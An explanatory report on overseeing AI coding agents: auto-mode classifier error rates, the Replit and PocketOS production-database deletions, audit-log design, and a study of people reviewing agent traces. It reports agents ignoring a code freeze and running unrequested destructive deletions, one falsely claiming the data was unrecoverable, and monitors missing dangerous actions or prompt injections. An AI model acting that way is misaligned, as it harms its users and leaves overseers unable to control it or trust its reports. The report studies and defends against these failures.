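The classifier receives the user's messages, a file of project instructions and Claude's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

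In the office manager's database example, such a classifier would receive the instruction to remove inactive accounts and the call that deletes forty accounts. The line "Removed 40 accounts with no orders since 2021" could not mislead it, because that line would not be part of its input. But the input would also leave out the database's replies, so the classifier could not check whether the accounts were inactive.

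Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed. It found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### Catch rates and false alarms

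A catch rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks. Software that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but would have been unusable. In March, Anthropic published figures for misses and false alarms, based on ordinary actions by its employees, a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and artificial attempts to leak data.

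| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, then at the rates for real cases the quick check alone would catch about nine of them and wrongly block 849 harmless actions. With the reasoning step, the classifier would catch about eight but wrongly block only 40. About five in every six of its blocks would still be mistaken, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones.

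*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who keep running into false denials may disable a guardrail or grant the agent broader permissions. Auto mode limits the disruption from false denials by sending most blocks back to Claude, which tries another way without involving the user.

The August comparison doesn't include a false alarm rate for the testers or the updated classifier. Ordinary users refuse only 3 per cent of prompts, so they cannot be blocking many harmless ones. The classifier's latest false alarm rate in the two accounts is 0.4 per cent, from March, before Anthropic updated the classifier. The 17 per cent miss rate from March is imprecise because it represents about nine misses among 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent.

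An outside test found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions, partly because the classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 37 per cent of all actions that changed something. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not claim to contradict Anthropic's figures. They attribute the gap to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the test shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases. The test also dates from April, before the August improvements.

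### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the post does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to be ones the classifier handles well.

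The testers also had no code or customers of their own to protect. This could have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic also reports evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

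That evidence has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. If developers switch to manual approval for risky work, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well. An AI model also graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the safety system never flagged. Both kinds of evidence favor auto mode and their weaknesses differ, so auto mode probably works better than approving prompts out of habit, though the size of its advantage is much less certain.

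Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, takes a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. If a company's agents attempted 100 such commands a year, about 11 would run under auto mode and 86 under reviewers like the testers. Longer unattended runs could also increase the number of attempts.

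Willison worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, and here he wants more independent confirmation. The published results vary widely:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, though part of the test set consisted of attacks that Anthropic had already seen.
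- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, reported no successes in 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, so they amount to less evidence than 720 unrelated attacks would.
- *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports later results from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose attacks succeeded in three or four runs out of five, depending on the version. He cautioned that such small samples do not give a general success rate.

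Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on any reviewer.

### When a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems, and that switching to it could be a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully.

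The company has just reported a human catch rate of 13.6 per cent, but this advice makes sense if the person reviews a few actions they already know to be risky instead of hundreds that are nearly all harmless. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work. Vorwerck reports that Kunsman leaves the mode when a session touches production infrastructure and then verifies each call by hand. He expects danger at that point, and he knows the systems well enough to recognise it.

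Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Switching back to manual approval restores the permission prompt but doesn't ensure that the developer reads it.

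## Two deleted databases and the value of undo

Someone who misses a dangerous command may still be able to reverse it if the system allows that. Coding agents deleted one company's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. Neither founder stopped the deletion, but both got their data back, one after the agent had told him recovery was impossible.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, his instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters.

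Lemkin knew before the deletion that these instructions were not working. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he described starting work the previous morning despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, the agent had deleted the production database.

SaaStr says the agent received empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr does not say how long the deletion took or whether the commands appeared on Lemkin's screen, so we cannot tell whether someone watching could have stopped them.

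Lemkin found out afterwards and questioned the agent. It admitted the deletion, calling it a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). It also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state because it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, as the software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts.

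### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The day after the deletion, its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

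The two accounts agree on the main events. A coding agent found a Railway access token, a string that works like a password, on a PocketOS computer. It used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the storage volume holding the production database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had been doing routine work in *staging*, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

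Crane reports that the deletion took seconds. Railway does not say how long it took, but confirms that such requests took effect immediately and that customers could not undo them. The first four rows of the timeline come from Crane, and the last from a post of his that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
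| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent sends the request and Railway deletes the volume |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive and head of solutions on X |
| Saturday morning | People arrive to collect rental vehicles, and the rental businesses have no record of their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data, and PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
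| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Nobody could have reacted fast enough once the agent had sent the request. The agent had earlier looked for a token in a file unrelated to its task, which was a sign of trouble, but in a trace that could look like a routine file search. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so even if a permission prompt had appeared, a reader would have had to look up the code to learn that it meant the production database.

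A person has a better chance of limiting the damage when an agent deletes things one by one. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case involving Claude Code. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second. Someone who, like the office manager in the earlier example, needed 33 seconds to notice, understand and stop the deletion would have lost about 15,000 files and saved the other 33,000.

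### Asking the agent what happened

Questioning the agent is tempting in an emergency because it replies in seconds, in plain language, and seems to be the only source of information about what happened. Lemkin also had no developer to tell him where else to look. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* observes that he seemed to believe the agent's claim that nothing could be undone.

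He had some reason to doubt it. A few days into the project, he had asked the agent to write an apology email and considered the result full of lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. But an admission of guilt can make a witness seem honest about everything else. The agent had direct evidence of the deletion because it had run it, but whether older copies existed depended on Replit's systems, and SaaStr says the agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation on backups. SaaStr calls the false answer deception as well as hallucination, but an agent without that information could have given the same answer without intending to deceive.

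Lemkin could have found a better answer in Replit's public quick-start guide, which said that a rollback also reversed "any database changes". The passage quoted by The Stack is 46 words long and takes about 12 seconds to read at normal speed, though finding it would have taken longer. It described the rollback as affecting the "development environment", so a worried reader might have wondered whether live data was included. The rollback did cover live data, because Replit used the same database for development and live use.

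Trying the restore was a more direct test. Neon, whose database technology Replit used for restores, had described the feature before the incident. Replit saved each version of an app, including its data, as a checkpoint, and users could preview earlier versions in a browser. Lemkin could have looked for his missing records there without asking the agent.

In the PocketOS case, however, Railway's documentation overstated the damage. Crane quotes its warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee said in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through this route were immediate and permanent. Railway nevertheless recovered PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups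 at another site, but does not say which copy its engineers used. Only someone with access to Railway's storage could have found out whether the data was recoverable, so Crane was right to contact the company within minutes.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken several of its rules. Crane presents this as a confession. Parts of it can be checked, because Railway confirms the request, the rules were in the agent's instructions, and Crane knew he had not asked for a deletion. The guess is harder to verify. The agent may well have mistaken production for staging, but an explanation written after the event can be plausible without reflecting the agent's actual reasoning, so this one is weak evidence.

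The same caution applies to SaaStr's statement that Replit's agent "panicked". An engineer trying to prevent another deletion would learn more from the query that returned no results and the command the agent ran next.

Questions for the agent should also wait because, as Abdelwahab warns, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it. The user should first cut off its access to the database, then look for copies, and only then ask the agent for an explanation, which may suggest where to look in the logs.

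### Checking after the action

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal for building agents around undo. It describes "post-facto LLM validation", in which users check an action's effects afterward instead of checking the action in advance, and roll them back if they are wrong. The proposed software would provide an undo function and *damage confinement*, which limits how much harm an action can do.

Undo is appealing because people often find a result easier to judge than a command. An office manager who can't read database code can still see that 3,000 customer records have disappeared. Undo also lets the agent work without waiting for approval. But the user has to notice the problem while undo is still possible.

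Delayed deletion, or *soft deletion*, gives people more time to undo a mistake. The system marks the data as deleted but does not erase it until a set period has passed. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, already gave them 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. The agent sent its request through Railway's programming interface, which had no such delay. If it had, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left to reverse the deletion when he raised the alarm.

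Even 48 hours can be too short. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so the period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company with no staff working that weekend would have discovered the loss on Monday, after the system had erased the data.

Backups can extend the time budget to weeks or months, and how much recent data a restore loses depends on how often the system makes them. Before the incident, Railway offered three schedules, which customers could combine:

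| Backup schedule | How long Railway keeps each copy | Most data lost by restoring the latest copy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 27 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 30 days |

The last column is accurate only if every scheduled backup succeeds, the latest copy predates the damage, and the backups survive the action they are meant to reverse. Crane's main complaint was that one request appeared to delete both the database and its backups.

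When test and production systems are separate, an agent that wrecks a test database does no harm to live data, and nobody has to react quickly. SaaStr had not realised that its systems were not separated. PocketOS did have a staging environment, but its agent found a token that also worked on production. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. He also says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both agents had access to the production database while working on a test system, which damage confinement is supposed to prevent.

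### What the companies changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July 2025 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to SaaStr, Replit then began to create separate development and production databases automatically and limited the agent to development by default. It also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and announced a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a code freeze.

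The separation also changed how undo works. In 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explained that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Restoring production data requires a separate procedure. This makes sense for an app with customers, because undoing a faulty code change should not erase their latest orders. But someone who remembers how Lemkin recovered his data could now run a rollback and wrongly assume it had restored everything.

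On 1 May 2026, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers choose the scope of a token. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

These changes apply some of GoEX's ideas to particular services. By December 2025, Masad was arguing that coding agents would inevitably make mistakes and should therefore run on systems that can reverse every operation. Many agents still work on systems without that protection. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database in July 2026 after confusing production with a test environment. Backups recovered only part of the data.

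### What undo cannot reverse

An undo function covers only the kinds of damage its designers planned for. Railway's delay protects a deleted volume, but not data erased from a volume that still exists. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer who had erased data inside a database asked Railway for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. Railway had no volume deletion to cancel, because the volume still existed.

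Restoring one system can also make it inconsistent with others. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. The later recovery brought back the bookings, but people had already arrived on Saturday to collect vehicles from businesses that could not find their reservations. PocketOS would have needed the data back overnight to prevent that.

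A company cannot undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email. If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it to stop further use, but cannot take back anything a stranger has already copied. The company has to prevent harmful actions of this kind by requiring a person's approval, blocking them automatically or never giving the agent the access it would need.

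## What an agent's record must contain

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could confirm which request the agent had sent, but nobody could confirm the agent's explanation for sending it. Nian and colleagues set out what a system would have to store for an investigator to find out more. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

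### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated rule, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the protection that keeps the evidence from silent alteration. Each part depends on a condition, and each condition has two metrics.

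| Part | Condition | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| s, action | *Action recoverability*: an auditor can reconstruct every action that matters to a rule | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of those actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| c, context | *Lifecycle coverage*: the record shows the phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of phases in the record. Gap burden (GB): total steps or time in the missing phases |
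| ν, compliance | *Policy checkability*: software can tell from the record whether the agent broke the rule | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of rules the record can settle. Audit detection latency (ADL): time from a violation until the record can settle it |
| r, responsibility | *Responsibility attribution*: the record leads from the action back to whoever started it | Attribution completeness (AC): share of actions with a complete chain. Attribution chain depth (ACD): average number of links recovered |
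| σ, integrity | *Evidence integrity*: alterations to the record show | Integrity strength (IS): a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost (VC): time needed to verify the whole record |

Suppose the agent took four actions that matter. It read a customer record, called the outside service, tried to send one email and then sent another. If the log contains three of these, ACR is 3/4. If reconstructing each action requires four fields (tool, input, result and time) and the log has only the tool and the time, RF is 2/4. A company that reported only ACR could reach 100 per cent with a log that listed only tool names.

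In the paper's fuller version of the case, a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. Context matters because, without those phases, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent reworded its message to get past the check. GB is included because LPC counts all phases equally, so a log with nine of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

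Responsibility can also pass through a chain of agents. If one agent hands a task to another and the log shows only the second agent's call to an outside service, the auditor can't tell who started the work. A partly recovered chain does not count toward AC.

By this definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, ADL, ACD and VC, have no threshold. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so a company could choose values that its log already meets.

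### One missing field

Suppose the rule is "no email without approval" and the log holds this entry:

| Time | Event | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Agent sends email | client | m7 |

Nobody can tell from this whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three outcomes: "comply", "violate" and "undecidable", written ⊥. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, and let L be the log. They prove that if any field in F is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, then π(L) = ⊥. This is because deciding the rule requires every field in F, and nothing else in the log can replace the missing one.

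They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is useful before an agent runs. An engineer can list the fields that each rule needs and compare the list with the log format. For the email rule, the log needs an entry for the approval and a way to connect it to the email:

| Entry | Time | Event | Message | Authorised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:30 | Agent asks Dana for approval | m7 | |
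| 2 | 14:02:40 | Dana approves | m7 | |
| 3 | 14:03:10 | Agent sends email | m7 | entry 2 |

Software can now follow entry 3 back to entry 2 and check that the approval came first and covered the same message. If m7 is a code computed from the exact text, a reworded email would have a different code, and the software would report a violation.

If entry 2 were missing, the verdict would depend on how the company logs approvals. When the system records every approval automatically, a missing entry means the agent broke the rule. When people sometimes approve emails in a chat window, the gap may only mean that nobody wrote the approval down. An explicit entry such as "no approval given" avoids the ambiguity.

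A log can also contain all the right information without linking the entries that belong to the same case. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system in which agents check the identities of consumer credit applicants. The tools' logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from an applicant's case could not reliably find the tool calls behind the decision. The developers then added a case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Afterwards, internal auditors could reconstruct the whole chain of calls from the case number alone. The records behind this account are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

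The method works only for rules that software can test by comparing fields. Someone would still have to read the email to check a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", so the approval record would not settle the recipient's complaint. The times show that Dana had 70 seconds, enough to read about 280 words at normal speed, but entry 2 does not show that she read anything. The times would also reveal an approval too quick for her to have read the email, such as three seconds for two pages.

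### What a hash chain can show

The integrity scale has four levels. At level 0, someone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together. Level 2 adds a *hash chain*, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one letter changes the fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so each fingerprint depends on everything earlier in the log. The log below, in which Dana refused, uses made-up four-character fingerprints, but real ones are much longer.

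| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks Dana to approve m7 | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Dana refuses m7 | 3fa1 | 9c20 |
| 3 | Agent sends m7 | 9c20 | e57b |

Suppose someone changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The new text produces a different fingerprint, say 41d8, but entry 3 still contains the old one, 9c20, and the mismatch exposes the change. To hide it, the forger has to correct entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint, and then correct every later entry in turn. Someone who can rewrite the entire log can do this, so a person or system outside the forger's reach should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Signatures make forgery harder because the forger also needs the secret signing key. They also let an outsider verify the record without relying on the company's system.

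None of this reveals an event the system never recorded. If the agent sends a second email by a route the logger does not cover, the three entries still fit together. Numbering the entries exposes a gap in the middle of a log, but as Guda and colleagues point out, a call that bypasses the checkpoint never gets a number. If someone removes the last entries, the shorter chain also passes unless the auditor knows how long it should be. Comparing the log with an independent source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages, could reveal both problems.

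A signature does not make an entry true either. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog, that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced the content. The invented example log in their paper contains an accidental mistake. An agent reports that it has added code to a new file, but the fingerprint recorded for that file is that of an empty file. Signing the log would have preserved the mistake.

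Kainan and Hershman also want the log store and the signing key kept where the agent's tools cannot reach them, because an agent that could rewrite its log before signing could produce a false record with a valid signature. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion had to deal with spoofed tool calls, as a later section describes. A signature cannot prove that nobody altered the log before it was signed, so the protection has to be in place from the start.

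### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies, all using tools they built themselves. The first tool scans an agent's code for security flaws without running it. In six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

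These are security flaws rather than gaps in records, but the paper argues that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible when an attacker could take over a tool and falsify its output, but a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it accurately. The count may also include many false positives. When the group scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its extensions, so the false-positive rate may be lower for the six projects. The 617 findings show that these projects probably need security work, but they don't show how many would fail an audit.

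The second study tested the checkpoint that produced the 8.3-millisecond figure. The checkpoint intercepts a tool call, searches the inputs for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The researchers timed 1,000 calls in a row. In separate tests, the checkpoint blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The attack result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected the attacks themselves, 48 is a small sample, and real attackers would adapt.

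The checkpoint's record shows which component made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents that led to it, so it only partly meets the responsibility condition in the group's own framework.

In the third study, researchers examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method uses a secret key to subtly bias each agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can later test which agent wrote which passage. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its score for naming the right agent was only 22 to 24 per cent, against 0 to 4 per cent for other methods.

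This could help when someone pastes the agents' work into a report and the original log is lost. But the company must have built in the signal beforehand. The signal also identifies only who wrote a text, not which commands ran or whether anyone approved them, so it could not settle the question about the email rule. Nian and colleagues say that recovery cannot replace good logging, and that they have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish.

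### When the answer comes too late

Suppose the company's log meets all seven thresholds, and an auditor checks it on the last day of each month. On the 1st, the agent sends a confidential price list to a competitor without approval. On the 30th, the auditor finds the violation and a signed record of every step. Although the system was auditable throughout, the competitor has had the prices for four weeks by then.

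Setting a limit on ADL would not fix this, because the delay is formally defined to end when the record could settle the question, whether or not anyone has looked. If the log entry appeared within a second of the email, ADL is at most one second, even though nobody knew for 29 days. To prevent harm, an overseer needs a separate limit on the time until a person knows, based on the time budget. For example, if a deletion is reversible for 48 hours, an alert has to reach someone within that time, even at the weekend.

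*Alerts* are possible because software can check a decidable rule as each entry arrives. An email with no approval could trigger a message within seconds, or a checkpoint could block it before it goes out. The software should also raise an alert when a rule is undecidable. Kainan and Hershman insist that a missing record must never count as a pass. They warn that GitHub, the site where many developers share code, treats a required check as satisfied if it reports that it was skipped, so a check that finds no record has to report failure.

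The credit system had no such alert. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy document was still waiting for sign-off, so the agent kept using the old version and put customers through a check they no longer needed. Guda and colleagues report that internal auditors, rather than the agent or its monitoring, discovered this. They propose sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval.

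An *index* lets the overseer find the right entries without searching the whole log. If every entry has a case number, the work of reconstructing a case depends on the size of the case, not the size of the log. Guda and colleagues derive this mathematically and do not report measured times. Even with an index, if a case has 40 entries of about 20 words each in a log of ten million, the overseer has 800 words to read. That takes more than three minutes, so an alert should point to the two or three entries that triggered it.

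Kainan and Hershman also want records indexed by finished work and by tool, so that people can find the agent sessions behind a piece of work or every session that used a particular tool. If someone discovers on Monday that a tool has been compromised since Thursday, they can use the tool index to find the work they need to recheck.

The overseer also needs a *link from each action to its authorisation*, preferably with the original words. In one of the auto mode errors described earlier, the classifier treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. A developer who saw that instruction beside the command could spot the mismatch in seconds. In the PocketOS deletion, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so there would have been no authorisation to link to. A checkpoint that refused any deletion without a valid link could have stopped it without relying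 on the overseer to react in time.

### Who should log what

The international consensus on AI safety research that came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents, and it divides the work. Those who develop agents should build logging that captures:

- inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes;
- reasoning, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

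Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Organisations that deploy agents should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' logs consistent with each other.

This goes further than the five conditions on reasoning, and also on speed, because it requires alerts. Nian and colleagues concentrate on actions that matter to a rule and do not require a record of everything inside the model. An agent's stated reasons can be unfaithful, so they cannot replace a record of the command itself. The list for developers does not mention approvals by name, so a team that followed it item by item could log the agent's rejected plans and still be unable to check the email rule.

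Kainan and Hershman propose a format in which each agent session produces a log. When a piece of work is finished, such as a set of code changes, software outside the agent signs a statement that identifies the work, the models and tools involved, and an accountable owner. The statement can also list the policies the agent received, the reviewers and the fingerprint of every session log. In their example, three sessions lead to one code change, and the signed statement appears 18 seconds after the work ends. A release gate can block the change if the statement is missing or breaks a rule.

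This suits software development, where a change can wait for checks before it reaches customers. It would not stop an agent from deleting a live database halfway through a session, and the paper leaves real-time protection to future work. The paper also does not report on the system in operation. JFrog sells the kind of registry where companies would store these statements.

The format can also leave gaps. Each event in a session log must have an identifier, a type and a time, but details such as the tool's inputs are optional. A log could therefore satisfy the format and carry a valid signature without showing whether the agent followed the email rule. In the example with a human reviewer, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, ada@myorg.com. A company that wants independent review would need a rule that the two names differ.

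### Keeping the record

A record is useful only if it still exists when someone asks for it. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that after an incident in which employees used AI tools without permission, old log entries start to disappear immediately because systems keep them for a limited time. Firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to go first, although they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. Some organisations search for three days before reporting that they cannot find a log or never kept it.

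This is one practitioner's experience, and it concerns employees more than agents, but the problem carries over. If a company keeps agent logs for 30 days and a customer complains after 45, the quality of the entries no longer matters. A company can test for this cheaply by picking an action from two months ago and asking someone to reconstruct it. (Some laws set minimum periods, which a later section covers.)

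Storing a log need not be expensive if it leaves out bulky results. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and each log entry takes up 5 kilobytes. The log would grow by about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. If it also kept a one-megabyte table from each call, it would grow by more than 3.6 terabytes a year. The company could instead store only a fingerprint of each table. An investigator could then confirm that a surviving copy was genuine, but could not recover the table's contents if no copy survived.

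Privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete record. An agent's log may contain customers' details, private messages and passwords, which makes it attractive to thieves, and under data protection law companies should keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but acknowledge they have not shown which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

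The credit system reduces the problem earlier. Software extracts only the fields that the identity check needs and replaces personal details with codes before the language model receives them. The table that matches codes to people never leaves the company's controlled systems. The agent cannot decide cases that depend on information outside those fields, so a person handles them.

Kainan and Hershman present their signed statements as a way to keep evidence when a company has to delete the underlying logs for privacy reasons. The statement would still show the owner, the tools and the result. But if the approval appeared only in the deleted log, an auditor would again be unable to tell whether the email rule was followed, because the log's text can't be recovered from its fingerprint.

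The company can avoid this by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. Checking the approval requires only the code for the message, the two times, Dana's name and her decision. These take up little space and reveal little, so the company could keep them for years. Investigating what the email disclosed requires its text. The company could encrypt the text, limit who can open it and delete it after a few months, as long as that leaves recipients enough time to complain.

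## How people find errors in a display of agent steps

A person checking an agent's finished work usually doesn't know whether anything went wrong and has to find out from the trace on the screen, whereas an investigator who starts from a customer's complaint knows which action to look up in the log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check finished work with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses websites and runs code. They ran three studies with 12 participants each and redesigned the trace as they went.

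### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer. Beside the text, the user can watch the agent's browser live or go through saved screenshots.

The participants in the first study worked for a large technology company and knew about agents, but had not used this one. Each ran three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer.

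The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one after Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted it.

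The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza gave a wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

These figures measure the person and the agent together, so they are not a catch rate. Two participants asked for resident prices, but the agent never found any. The right answer was also partly a matter of opinion. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The researchers marked leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

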